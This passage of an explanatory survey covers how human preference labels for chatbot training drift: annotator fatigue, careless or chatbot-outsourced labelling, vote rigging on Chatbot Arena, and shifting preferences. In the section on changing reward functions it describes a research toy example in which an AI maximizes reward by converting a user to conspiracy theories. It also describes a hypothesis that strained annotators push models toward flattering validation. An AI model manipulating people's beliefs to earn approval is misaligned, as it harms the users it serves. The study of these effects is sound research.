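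Some of these jumps may be chance, since each rate depends on a few dozen "annoying" labels at most. The annotators had analysed the first batch before labelling the second, and the first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. If the jumps are real, something that happened between sessions caused them, and a model of people slowly tiring within a session would not account for them.

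### When one label affects the next

Labels can also depend on what the annotator has just seen. One of the Estonian annotators described starting to look for signs of objectivity after rating several subjective texts in a row, and felt that this made the next texts seem more objective than they would have after a run of dry ones. Gailit and colleagues point to similar effects in earlier research, including Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) on ratings of emotional intensity and later studies of product reviews and hate speech.

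The mix of items can matter as well as their order. Zamaraeva and colleagues had found almost nothing annoying in papers from 2019, but they kept some of those papers in their second batch, partly because people may apply a category more or less readily when it becomes rarer.

Sequence effects break the assumption that errors are independent, but they don't have to produce a trend. If each annotator sees the items in a different random order, the effects will partly cancel when researchers average the labels. If everyone sees the same order, they may all misjudge the same item in the same way. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a fixed order would also concentrate the effects of fatigue on the last items, which everyone would label when most tired.

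A side-by-side comparison cancels any sequence effect that shifts both responses equally, just as it cancels a rater's growing strictness. But a run of long-winded answers could lead a rater to favor the shorter response in the next pair. None of these studies tested this with chatbot responses.

### How little anyone has measured in preference labelling

No public study appears to clearly measure how fatigue affects people who compare chatbot responses. The closest evidence is three numbers from Du (2025), *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, which proposes replacing the usual choice between A and B with sliders for how much the annotator supports and opposes each response. Fifteen professional annotators tried three interfaces, five people on each.

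Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when people chose between A and B, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale and by 0.03 when they used sliders, but does not define quality. If quality means agreement between annotators, which averaged 0.67 for A-or-B choices, a loss of 0.08 per hour would halve it in just over four hours. If it means something else, the decline could be much less serious. A different group of five people used each interface, so the rates may differ because some groups tired more easily, not because of the interfaces.

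The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares two sittings three days apart, so it can't show whether people became less reliable during either sitting.

Public preference datasets rarely contain the information needed to tell whether labels get worse as annotators tire or better as they learn. They often include timestamps but don't reliably identify annotators, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). They usually lack information about workload, breaks, time on task and what annotators were reading beforehand. Prior reading could matter if the same workers alternate between reviewing disturbing material and comparing ordinary answers.

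Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that prolonged strain could change which responses people prefer, as well as how reliably they choose. They propose ways to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. In their model, a response's reward depends on the annotator's state, and the reward model learns from the average of the resulting choices.

Suppose rested annotators prefer A by a reward difference of 1 and choose it 73% of the time, while strained annotators prefer B by 0.5 and choose A 38% of the time. If strained annotators provide 30% of the labels, A wins 62.5% of comparisons overall (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.38). Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5, half the difference for rested annotators alone.

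### The shapes of change

People's labels have changed in several different ways over time, and some have not changed at all:

| Shape | Where it appeared | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Decline across batches | Setswana tweets | The students' schedules changed too, and early labels may not have been independent |
| Sudden collapse, sometimes with recovery | A few CIFAR-10H workers | Rare, and researchers looked for them |
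| Decline during the day, with recovery at midday | Trainee radiologists | Cases may differ by time of day |
| Improvement | Experts labelling social influence | No right answers, and a clarifying session after the first round |
| Jumps between sessions | Annotators of "rather than" | Two people and few "annoying" labels |
| No change | Long-term crowdworkers | People who tire may leave |

An average over many annotators can hide whether most people have changed slightly or a few have changed a lot. Suppose the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 12% during a shift. Everyone may have become slightly less careful, or 5% of people may have started choosing at random and now get half their labels wrong, while the rest are as reliable as before (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%). Shorter shifts might help in the first case, but in the second a developer would do better to find the few people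 who are choosing at random. To tell the cases apart, developers need to track each annotator separately.

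## What do careless and outsourced labels look like?

Annotators who want to get through a shift without reading can click at random, click the same side every time, pick the longer response, or paste the task into a chatbot. Each habit produces a different kind of error, and collecting more labels corrects only some of these errors.

### Four shortcuts and their errors

Random clicks favour neither response, so the better one still comes out ahead if there are enough labels. But they also pull every win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of labels are random, the Bradley–Terry model estimates a reward difference of 3 as 2.3 and a difference of 1 as 0.9. Collecting more labels makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the shrinkage.

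Always clicking the same side has the same effect as clicking at random if the software shuffles the responses, since the better one is then on the left half the time. But if a new model's response always appears on the left, a tenth of labels are automatic clicks on the left, and the rest split evenly, the new model wins 55% of comparisons. Collecting more labels makes this false lead look more certain.

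Shuffling doesn't help against people who choose the longer answer. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public site where visitors compared anonymous answers, mostly from ten models that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

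These votes don't prove that anyone was careless, because the longer answer was often more complete. For example, a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters. But a visitor who always picked the longer answer without reading either would have matched 72% of the votes. That is higher than the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF, so a developer who looked only at agreement might mistake this visitor for a good annotator.

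When annotators paste the task into a chatbot, their labels reflect the chatbot's preferences. The chatbot may do better than a tired person on questions of fact, but its choices aren't evidence of what people want. Workers who use the same chatbot also make the same mistakes, which more labels won't correct. These workers will seem reliable because they agree with one another.

### What the usual checks catch

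An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it should get right. Huang, Wang and colleagues sometimes showed visitors a pair of answers, one of them off-topic, and visitors passed 100 of these 102 checks. The researchers still discarded 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes, using a minimum reading time and other filters.

Attention checks easily miss occasional lapses. Someone who clicks at random on one comparison in ten fails one check in twenty on average, and has a 77% chance of passing five in a row. The evidence from repeated items suggests that people who pass can also contradict themselves for reasons other than carelessness.

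Chatbots pass most such checks, but people who use them may still fail. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and logged their typing and pasting. The three chatbots they tried easily answered the survey's multiple-choice comprehension question, yet only 67% of suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used chatbots for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

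Gold items are tasks with known answers that developers use to test annotators. Preferences have no official answers, so developers have to choose items on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four test questions for a task of matching interview quotes to themes, all picked from examples with very high agreement. These gold items test only the clear cases, so an annotator who guesses on every close pair can still pass. If developers used disputed pairs instead, they would fail people for having different tastes.

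Checking response times can catch people who answer faster than anyone could read. The voting site for *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, sets a minimum reading time, limits how often people can vote, and checks that they are human. But timing checks can miss careless people who wait before answering, and may wrongly flag careful people who can tell from the first line that a response is wrong. They may also miss people who use chatbots to answer. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users typically took about 10 minutes and everyone else about 6, although that difference could be due to chance.

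Screening is also expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 people but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93.

### Monitoring people who disagree for good reasons

Companies often ask an expert to label some of the same items as an annotator and then compare the two. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works badly for preferences. In their model, an annotator labels each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The annotator then agrees with the expert with probability

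P(agree) = 1/2 + cη/2

Here c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) over all pairs, where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and q is the probability that the expert does. When the pairs are close, p and q are near 1/2, so c is near zero and the agreement rate is little help in estimating η.

If every pair has a reward difference of 1 and the expert shares the annotator's preferences, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 60.7% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 58.5% of the time. Even with 500 inspected labels, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 2 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the two annotators.

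Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one given the true preference probabilities. On three of four preference datasets, telling careful annotators from less careful ones required inspecting 100 to 500 labels per person. Far fewer were enough on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford to have experts inspect several hundred of them might as well pay the experts to do the labelling, though it would then need a way to check their work.

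Their alternative is to give annotators some pairs twice. A coin flip matches the first answer half the time. A careful annotator contradicts their first answer with probability δ/2, so the overall rate of self-agreement is

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

The expert's tastes no longer matter. If careful people never contradict themselves (δ = 0), someone who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats their answer 90% of the time, compared with 100% for someone who is always careful. That gap is much easier to detect.

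Real annotators may be less consistent. In the retest of chatbot preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 68% of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ was 0.64, and someone careful on only 80% of pairs would still repeat their choice 64% of the time, so the two rates are now only 4 points apart. Repeated pairs are better than an expert only if people agree with themselves more than with the expert.

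The formula also can't separate carelessness from honest wavering. Self-agreement of 90% could come from someone who is careful 80% of the time and never wavers, or from someone who is always careful but has a δ of 0.2. The model also treats every careless choice as a coin flip, so it misses careless people who follow a rule. The entries below follow from how each check works and are not measurements.

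| Shortcut | Question with an obvious answer | Minimum reading time | Repeated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | Fails half the time | Caught if fast | Contradicts the first answer half the time |
| Always clicking the left | Fails half the time | Caught if fast | Consistent unless the responses swap sides |
| Choosing the longer response | Passes if the right answer is longer | Caught if fast | Consistent |
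| Pasting into a chatbot | Usually passes | Usually missed | Consistent if the chatbot is |

Software that detects AI-written text is little use when a worker's answer is just A or B. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different test for workers who paste in a chatbot's answers. A language model labels the same items, and the test measures how far workers agree with one another beyond what those labels would predict. Workers who all copied the chatbot would show no extra agreement. The method works only under certain conditions, and the company needs labels from a model similar to the one the workers used.

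Companies can also tie pay to a monitoring score. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe care directly, but the shortfall shrinks as the company checks more labels. Checking four times as many labels cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with the fixed bonus. These results are theorems that assume an annotator's only shortcut is to flip a coin, but a real annotator paid for self-agreement could earn the maximum by always choosing the longer response.

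### Bad votes in chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors ask a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to rank the chatbots. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes three kinds of bad vote. Apathetic votes come from people who click at random, adversarial votes from people who want to promote a particular model, and arbitrary votes from people who try their best on questions with no clear winner.

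To test the first kind, they treated about 55,000 real votes as correct and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st and one stayed 21st. Since two of them moved in opposite directions, the random votes probably reshuffled models with similar scores. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many voters are apathetic.

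When 10% of votes came from an adversary promoting a model, that model rose in the rankings in all three cases, including from 21st to 17th in one and from 36th to 29th in another.

To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement on qualities such as reasoning and writing style ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others would therefore remove careful people too. The researchers suggest comparing how each voter ranks the models overall, because people tend to agree more about models than about single answers. They also argue that arbitrary votes are useful, since an even split can mean that two models are equally good.

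Later studies found that a handful of votes can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched the Chatbot Arena data for the most influential votes. Removing 2 of the 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of the top models had lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. As with reward models, a careless click on an easy pair can matter more than many honest votes on close ones. In MT-bench, a smaller dataset with expert annotators and carefully chosen questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

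But these were the worst possible votes to lose. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three chosen votes in the same data changed the leader, while up to 30 random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Thirty votes are far fewer than the 10% that Zhao and colleagues replaced, so the two results don't conflict.

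An attacker who adds votes needs more of them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from a simulation that about a thousand votes could shift a model's rank if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a more efficient attack that needs only hundreds of votes. When the first study appeared, Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings and was adding logins and more bot checks to its existing limits.

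### How often workers use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of how many crowd workers outsource their tasks to language models. The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts, and estimated from their typing and writing style that 33–46% had used a language model. The share may be lower for workers who choose between two responses, because chatbots summarize well and choosing takes much less effort than summarizing.

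Newer figures depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. They flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk as likely chatbot users, but only 8%, or four people, on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or running several accounts.

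People may still answer carelessly when they can't easily use a chatbot. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), observed chatbot use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 tasks. All of these workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it for a task at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of tasks, with no detectable increase from December 2022 to February 2026. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted tasks.

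The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does. The study covers research tasks on one platform and doesn't include the contractors who label preferences for AI companies.

About half of the assisted tasks involved choices, ratings or other short, fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted tasks, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. If preference labelling is similar, most projects would contain few chatbot labels, but one that hired a heavy chatbot user could contain thousands.

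### When the source of the labels changes

Chatbot use is also a form of drift, because it can change how the same comparison is labelled. Suppose annotators prefer the shorter of two responses 60% of the time. Halfway through the project, a fifth of them start pasting the task into a chatbot that always prefers the longer one. The shorter response now wins only 48% of comparisons (0.8 × 60%), although the annotators' own preferences haven't changed. The documentation would still describe all the labels as human preferences from the same group.

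The labels could drift again even if the workers' habits stay the same. A worker who keeps pasting tasks into the same website may get answers from a different model each time the provider updates it. Every major AI provider released new models after Xu and Malkin collected their data and before they analysed it.

The person behind an account can change too. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Companies such as Outlier pay according to local wages, so people in lower-paid countries can earn more through a European account. If an account changes hands during a project, both people's labels will appear under one annotator in the dataset.

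## Do preferences themselves change, and can the model change them?

Labels can also drift because people change their minds, sometimes because the world has changed and possibly because of the model they are helping to train.

### A new preference or a less reliable one?

Suppose an annotator prefers A in March and B in June. One reversed label is very weak evidence that anything has changed, because people often contradict themselves on close pairs anyway.

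Many labels on the same pair don't settle the matter either. If A's win rate falls from 73% to 62%, people may like A less than before, so that the reward difference has halved. They may also be tired and notice only half the difference. Adding a reliability factor β to the formula shows why these look the same:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Labels on one pair can't distinguish a change in preference from a change in reliability (β), because they determine only β multiplied by the reward difference. Labels on other pairs can help, because lower reliability moves every win rate towards 50% but never past it, while a new preference can reverse some pairs and leave others unchanged. Repeating a pair within one sitting also helps, since someone with a firm new preference will give the new answer both times.

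Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, applied this reasoning to a moral question by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list and number of children. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Over up to two weeks, 404 people completed at least three sessions.

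People gave an answer other than their own most common one about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. At 20%, two answers from the same person would match 68% of the time, the same rate as in the small retest of chatbot preferences.

To look for lasting change, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Random errors alone would make a person's models differ, but no more for sessions two weeks apart than for sessions a day apart. Agreement between the models fell as the gap grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12), which suggests a little real change and a lot of noise.

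For about half the participants, the models tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been tired and saving effort, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should discount the later choices in the first case and trust them in the second, but the choices look the same in both. The researchers conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

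### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Sometimes an event reverses a label without affecting anyone's taste. In the PRISM example, a person rejected "Jacob Zuma" as the name of South Africa's president. A careful annotator would have preferred that answer until February 2018, when it stopped being correct.

Slower changes are harder to detect, because the models and the voters usually change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) avoids part of this problem by studying 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters could choose one of the two answers, a tie or "both are bad".

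Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

Turnover among voters doesn't explain all of this. Among voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.9 points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also 1.25 points harsher for each month later they joined. But each "voter" in the data is an internet address, which several people may share, and only 6% of addresses were active for a month or more.

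People may also have asked harder questions as they learned what the models could do. Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts reduces the trend only slightly, to about 1.6 points a month. But this adjustment is limited, because the data don't include the prompts and the measured features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. On easy English prompts the trend was 1.3 points a month, so harder questions could explain part of the trend but are unlikely to explain all of it.

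During 2024, voters became harder to please without clearly changing which of the two answers they preferred. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't trend up or down, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

A developer who trains only on choices between A and B would therefore see little of this drift, while one who trains on thumbs-up ratings would see a lot. The drift can also affect comparisons when ties count as half a win for each side. Suppose a model wins two-thirds of decisive votes. If the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, the model's score falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead appears to shrink although neither model has changed.

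Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations. But the average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. The arrival of new top models had no consistent effect. "Both are bad" votes rose by 5 points when one version of GPT-4o appeared, but fell by 1.3 points when a version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared. Voters also didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model.

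### Judging a model against expectations

Annotators may also judge a model against its own past behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with a virtual dog. Crowdworkers had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and scored every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

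Each worker watched a dog take three walks. In the first two, the dog trampled the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third, every dog took the detour. On average, workers praised the first step of this detour only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. They scored it 9.8 if the dog had trampled the squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

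MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, because a policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. They model it with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the value of what the agent usually does there. If the bad, detour and best routes are worth 2, 5 and 8, the formula predicts that the detour will earn +3 after bad behaviour, 0 after detours and −3 after the best route. The workers' feedback fit this only roughly, since they punished dogs for repeating the detour instead of giving no reaction. They may have been annoyed that the dogs weren't learning.

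This kind of feedback is a problem for an algorithm that expects a fixed reward, because praise for an action fades or turns into criticism as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that treats each score as a comment on the agent's current behaviour. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, which could be because the agent has improved or because the trainers are tired. The dog experiment is better evidence for the first explanation, because all three groups did the same amount of work.

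When a rater compares two single responses, the baseline V cancels, as does the rater's growing strictness. In tasks with many steps, expectations can still matter because the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. The paper models annotators' choices between the two paths with a Bradley–Terry formula in which the advantages depend on how well the annotators believe the car can drive.

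The researchers tested this belief effect on people recruited online. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After removing inattentive participants and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group.

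People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen good driving. Neither group differed clearly from the control group.

The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected how confident people were. Seeing a crash might also make people more safety-minded in general, whatever they believe about this car. People who saw the crash described the car's skills less favourably, but that doesn't rule out a general fear of accidents.

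To test whether annotators' wrong beliefs about an agent matter, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world on simulated labels. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the simulated annotator knew this and −8.5 when the annotator assumed perfect control. An agent with perfect control scored 7.9 when the annotator knew this and 3.5 when the annotator expected random moves half the time. But for an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, assuming perfect control worked better than the correct belief.

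People can also change their answers because they know what the answers are for. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they wanted it to follow. In their own experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used training and different questions to change people's stated preferences, while trying not to change what those people valued. Someone's labels can therefore change even though they are just as careful as before and want the same things.

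### Getting used to a friendly model

Using a model for weeks can change how much people like it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make it either warm and eager to bond or cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

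After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Outside events can't easily explain this, since they would have affected both groups. Helpfulness ratings were stable, but they barely differed between the two groups, so there was little gap to close.

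Participants also became more attached to the warm versions while finding them less engaging. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the gap between the warm and cold versions grew mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

This is strong evidence that exposure changes ratings, but each person rated only one version. They may have come to judge it against itself, as the dog trainers did, and might still have chosen the warm version in a side-by-side comparison. This matters to developers because annotators usually judge a response after reading it once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such judgements overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in the long run.

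### Which preference should count?

A user who enjoys the model on the first day may be bored but attached a month later, which gives the developer two different targets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a mathematical model where an AI's actions can change the reward functions people use to judge it.

The usual model of reinforcement learning has states, actions and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can then be good according to the person's old preferences and bad according to their new ones.

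In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at 100. The total reward reaches zero at the second step and 100 at the third. An AI that maximizes total reward, with each step judged by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

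Sticking to people's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which preferences count and found serious drawbacks in all of them. Six of the rules are:

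| Preferences that count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Those at the start | May hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those people would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All possible ones, acting only if none would be worse off | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |

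Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF for chatbots resembles judging responses by the preferences people have at the end, because annotators judge responses after reading them. If a response persuades or flatters an annotator, the label rewards it for doing so. Showing another response alongside it may not prevent this, since a persuasive response can also change how the annotator sees the other one.

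These toy examples show that better measurement wouldn't settle which preference should count, though they don't show how much chatbots change annotators' preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe harmful influence in one story and welcome influence in another. If the videos taught Bob to enjoy vegetables instead, many people would side with his later preferences.

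### Could distressing work shift many annotators at once?

Working conditions could change preferences across a whole workforce, while a persuasive response might change one reader at a time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift, and they suspect that strained annotators would come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical advice. The strain might carry over from reviewing violent material or come from comparing many responses to prompts about abuse and self-harm.

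If strain makes 20% of labels 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in that answer's favour, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12.

Training can magnify this shift. In the ideal solution to the RLHF problem, a change of Δr in the reward difference between two responses multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(Δr/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If τ is 0.1, a change of 0.12 multiplies the comforting answer's odds by about 3.3.

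All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions but have not tested any of them:

- Annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material.
- The effect on models is strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest for factual questions.
- Models trained by annotators with different working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
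- Affected models offer more validation for each suggestion of advice or outside help.
- On prompts that fall between a request for support and a safety risk, affected models refuse less often.

Only the first prediction directly concerns annotators, and testing it would require companies' private records. The others concern finished models, which may be comforting for many reasons, including that the developer deliberately made them so. Rested annotators would probably also want more comfort in an answer about grief than in one about tax, so the second prediction could be true even if annotators weren't under strain. Most of the evidence that annotation work is distressing comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses.

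### What to correct and what to keep

Whether a changed label is an error depends on what the developer wants it to measure. When the facts have changed, the old labels are out of date, so averaging them with the new ones would be a mistake. When new annotators have different preferences from the old ones, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should serve.

Rising standards help show whether today's users are satisfied, but they distort comparisons between this year's model and last year's. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the current figure and one with the drift removed. They estimated each month's shift from pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracted that shift from the model's votes. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

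Praise for a clumsy dog's detour is also informative if the algorithm treats it as praise for an improvement. An annotator who prefers cautious driving is right if the car really is clumsy, but mistaken if they have only seen an older, clumsier version. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing annotators the agent's current behaviour from time to time. The labels would then change by design as the agent's abilities change.

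Changes in an annotator's judgments due to fatigue or strain are usually errors, because the annotator would probably not stand by them after a rest. There may be an exception when the user is distressed, because a strained annotator may better understand what that user needs. To check, a developer could ask the same annotators again after a break and also have distressed users judge the answers.

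Changes that the model causes are the hardest to classify. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that checking whether a system satisfies people's stated preferences can't tell us whether it respects those preferences or shapes them. It may help to ask what people agreed to beforehand. A student with an AI tutor and Bob might both give the AI top ratings at the end, but the student expected to leave with different views, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories.

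## What traces do these effects leave in fine-tuning data?

A preference label records which response somebody chose, but not whether that person was tired, had read the latest instructions or would have chosen differently a month earlier. Developers can investigate these possibilities only if they kept other information with the label.

### What a dataset needs to contain

Five kinds of information matter most:

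- The time of each label shows whether answers changed gradually or after a particular event.
- An annotator ID shows whether the same people changed or new people replaced them.
- The position within a session helps separate fatigue from a lasting change.
- Repeated items show how people label the same comparison at different times.
- The version of the instructions shows whether annotators were answering a different question.

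It also helps to know which model wrote each response and where the response appeared on screen. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, favoured the second response over the first. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have preferred whatever they read last.

### What public datasets contain

Anthropic's HH-RLHF files pair a chosen conversation with a rejected one and come in successive batches. The files don't record who gave a label, when, or how strong the preference was. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the participant, so other researchers could look for people who contradicted themselves.

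NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons, each with an overall preference and the individual preferences and short reasons of up to three annotators. This makes it useful for studying disagreement, but the listed fields don't include annotator IDs or dates, so nobody can check whether the same person keeps disagreeing with the others.

Chatbot Arena has released votes in several forms. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) contains the full text of 33,000 conversations, each with an anonymous user ID and the time. More than 13,000 users contributed about 2.5 conversations each on average, so few voted often enough for anyone to follow them over time. The 2024 log that Chen and colleagues analysed has 1.8 million votes with times and hashed voter IDs, but no prompts or answers.

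LMArena (2025), as the site was called by then, published 140,000 conversations with full text, a session ID and each vote's position in its session. The dataset's list of key fields doesn't include a voter ID or a timestamp.

Even a vote's position in a session is hard to interpret. After a vote on the redesigned site, people can continue the conversation with two new models, which both see the winning answer. Google's Gemini models did worse after the first vote in a session, but two of them declined less in the second vote when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. At least part of the change seems to come from the context rather than from tired voters.

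Tags can drift too. The share of prompts that LMArena tagged as "instruction following" fell largely because LMArena switched to a stricter AI model for tagging.

| Dataset | Information that comes with a label | Main obstacle to detecting drift |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Tranche | Nobody can follow one worker |
| PRISM | Participant ID and profile | People scored the same response twice only by accident |
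| HelpSteer3 | Up to three separate preferences, with reasons | No annotator IDs or dates in the listed fields |
| Arena votes, 2023 | User ID, time and full text | Few conversations per user |
| Arena votes, 2024 | Hashed voter ID and time | No prompts or answers |
| Arena votes, 2025 | Session, position in it and full text | No voter ID or time in the listed key fields |

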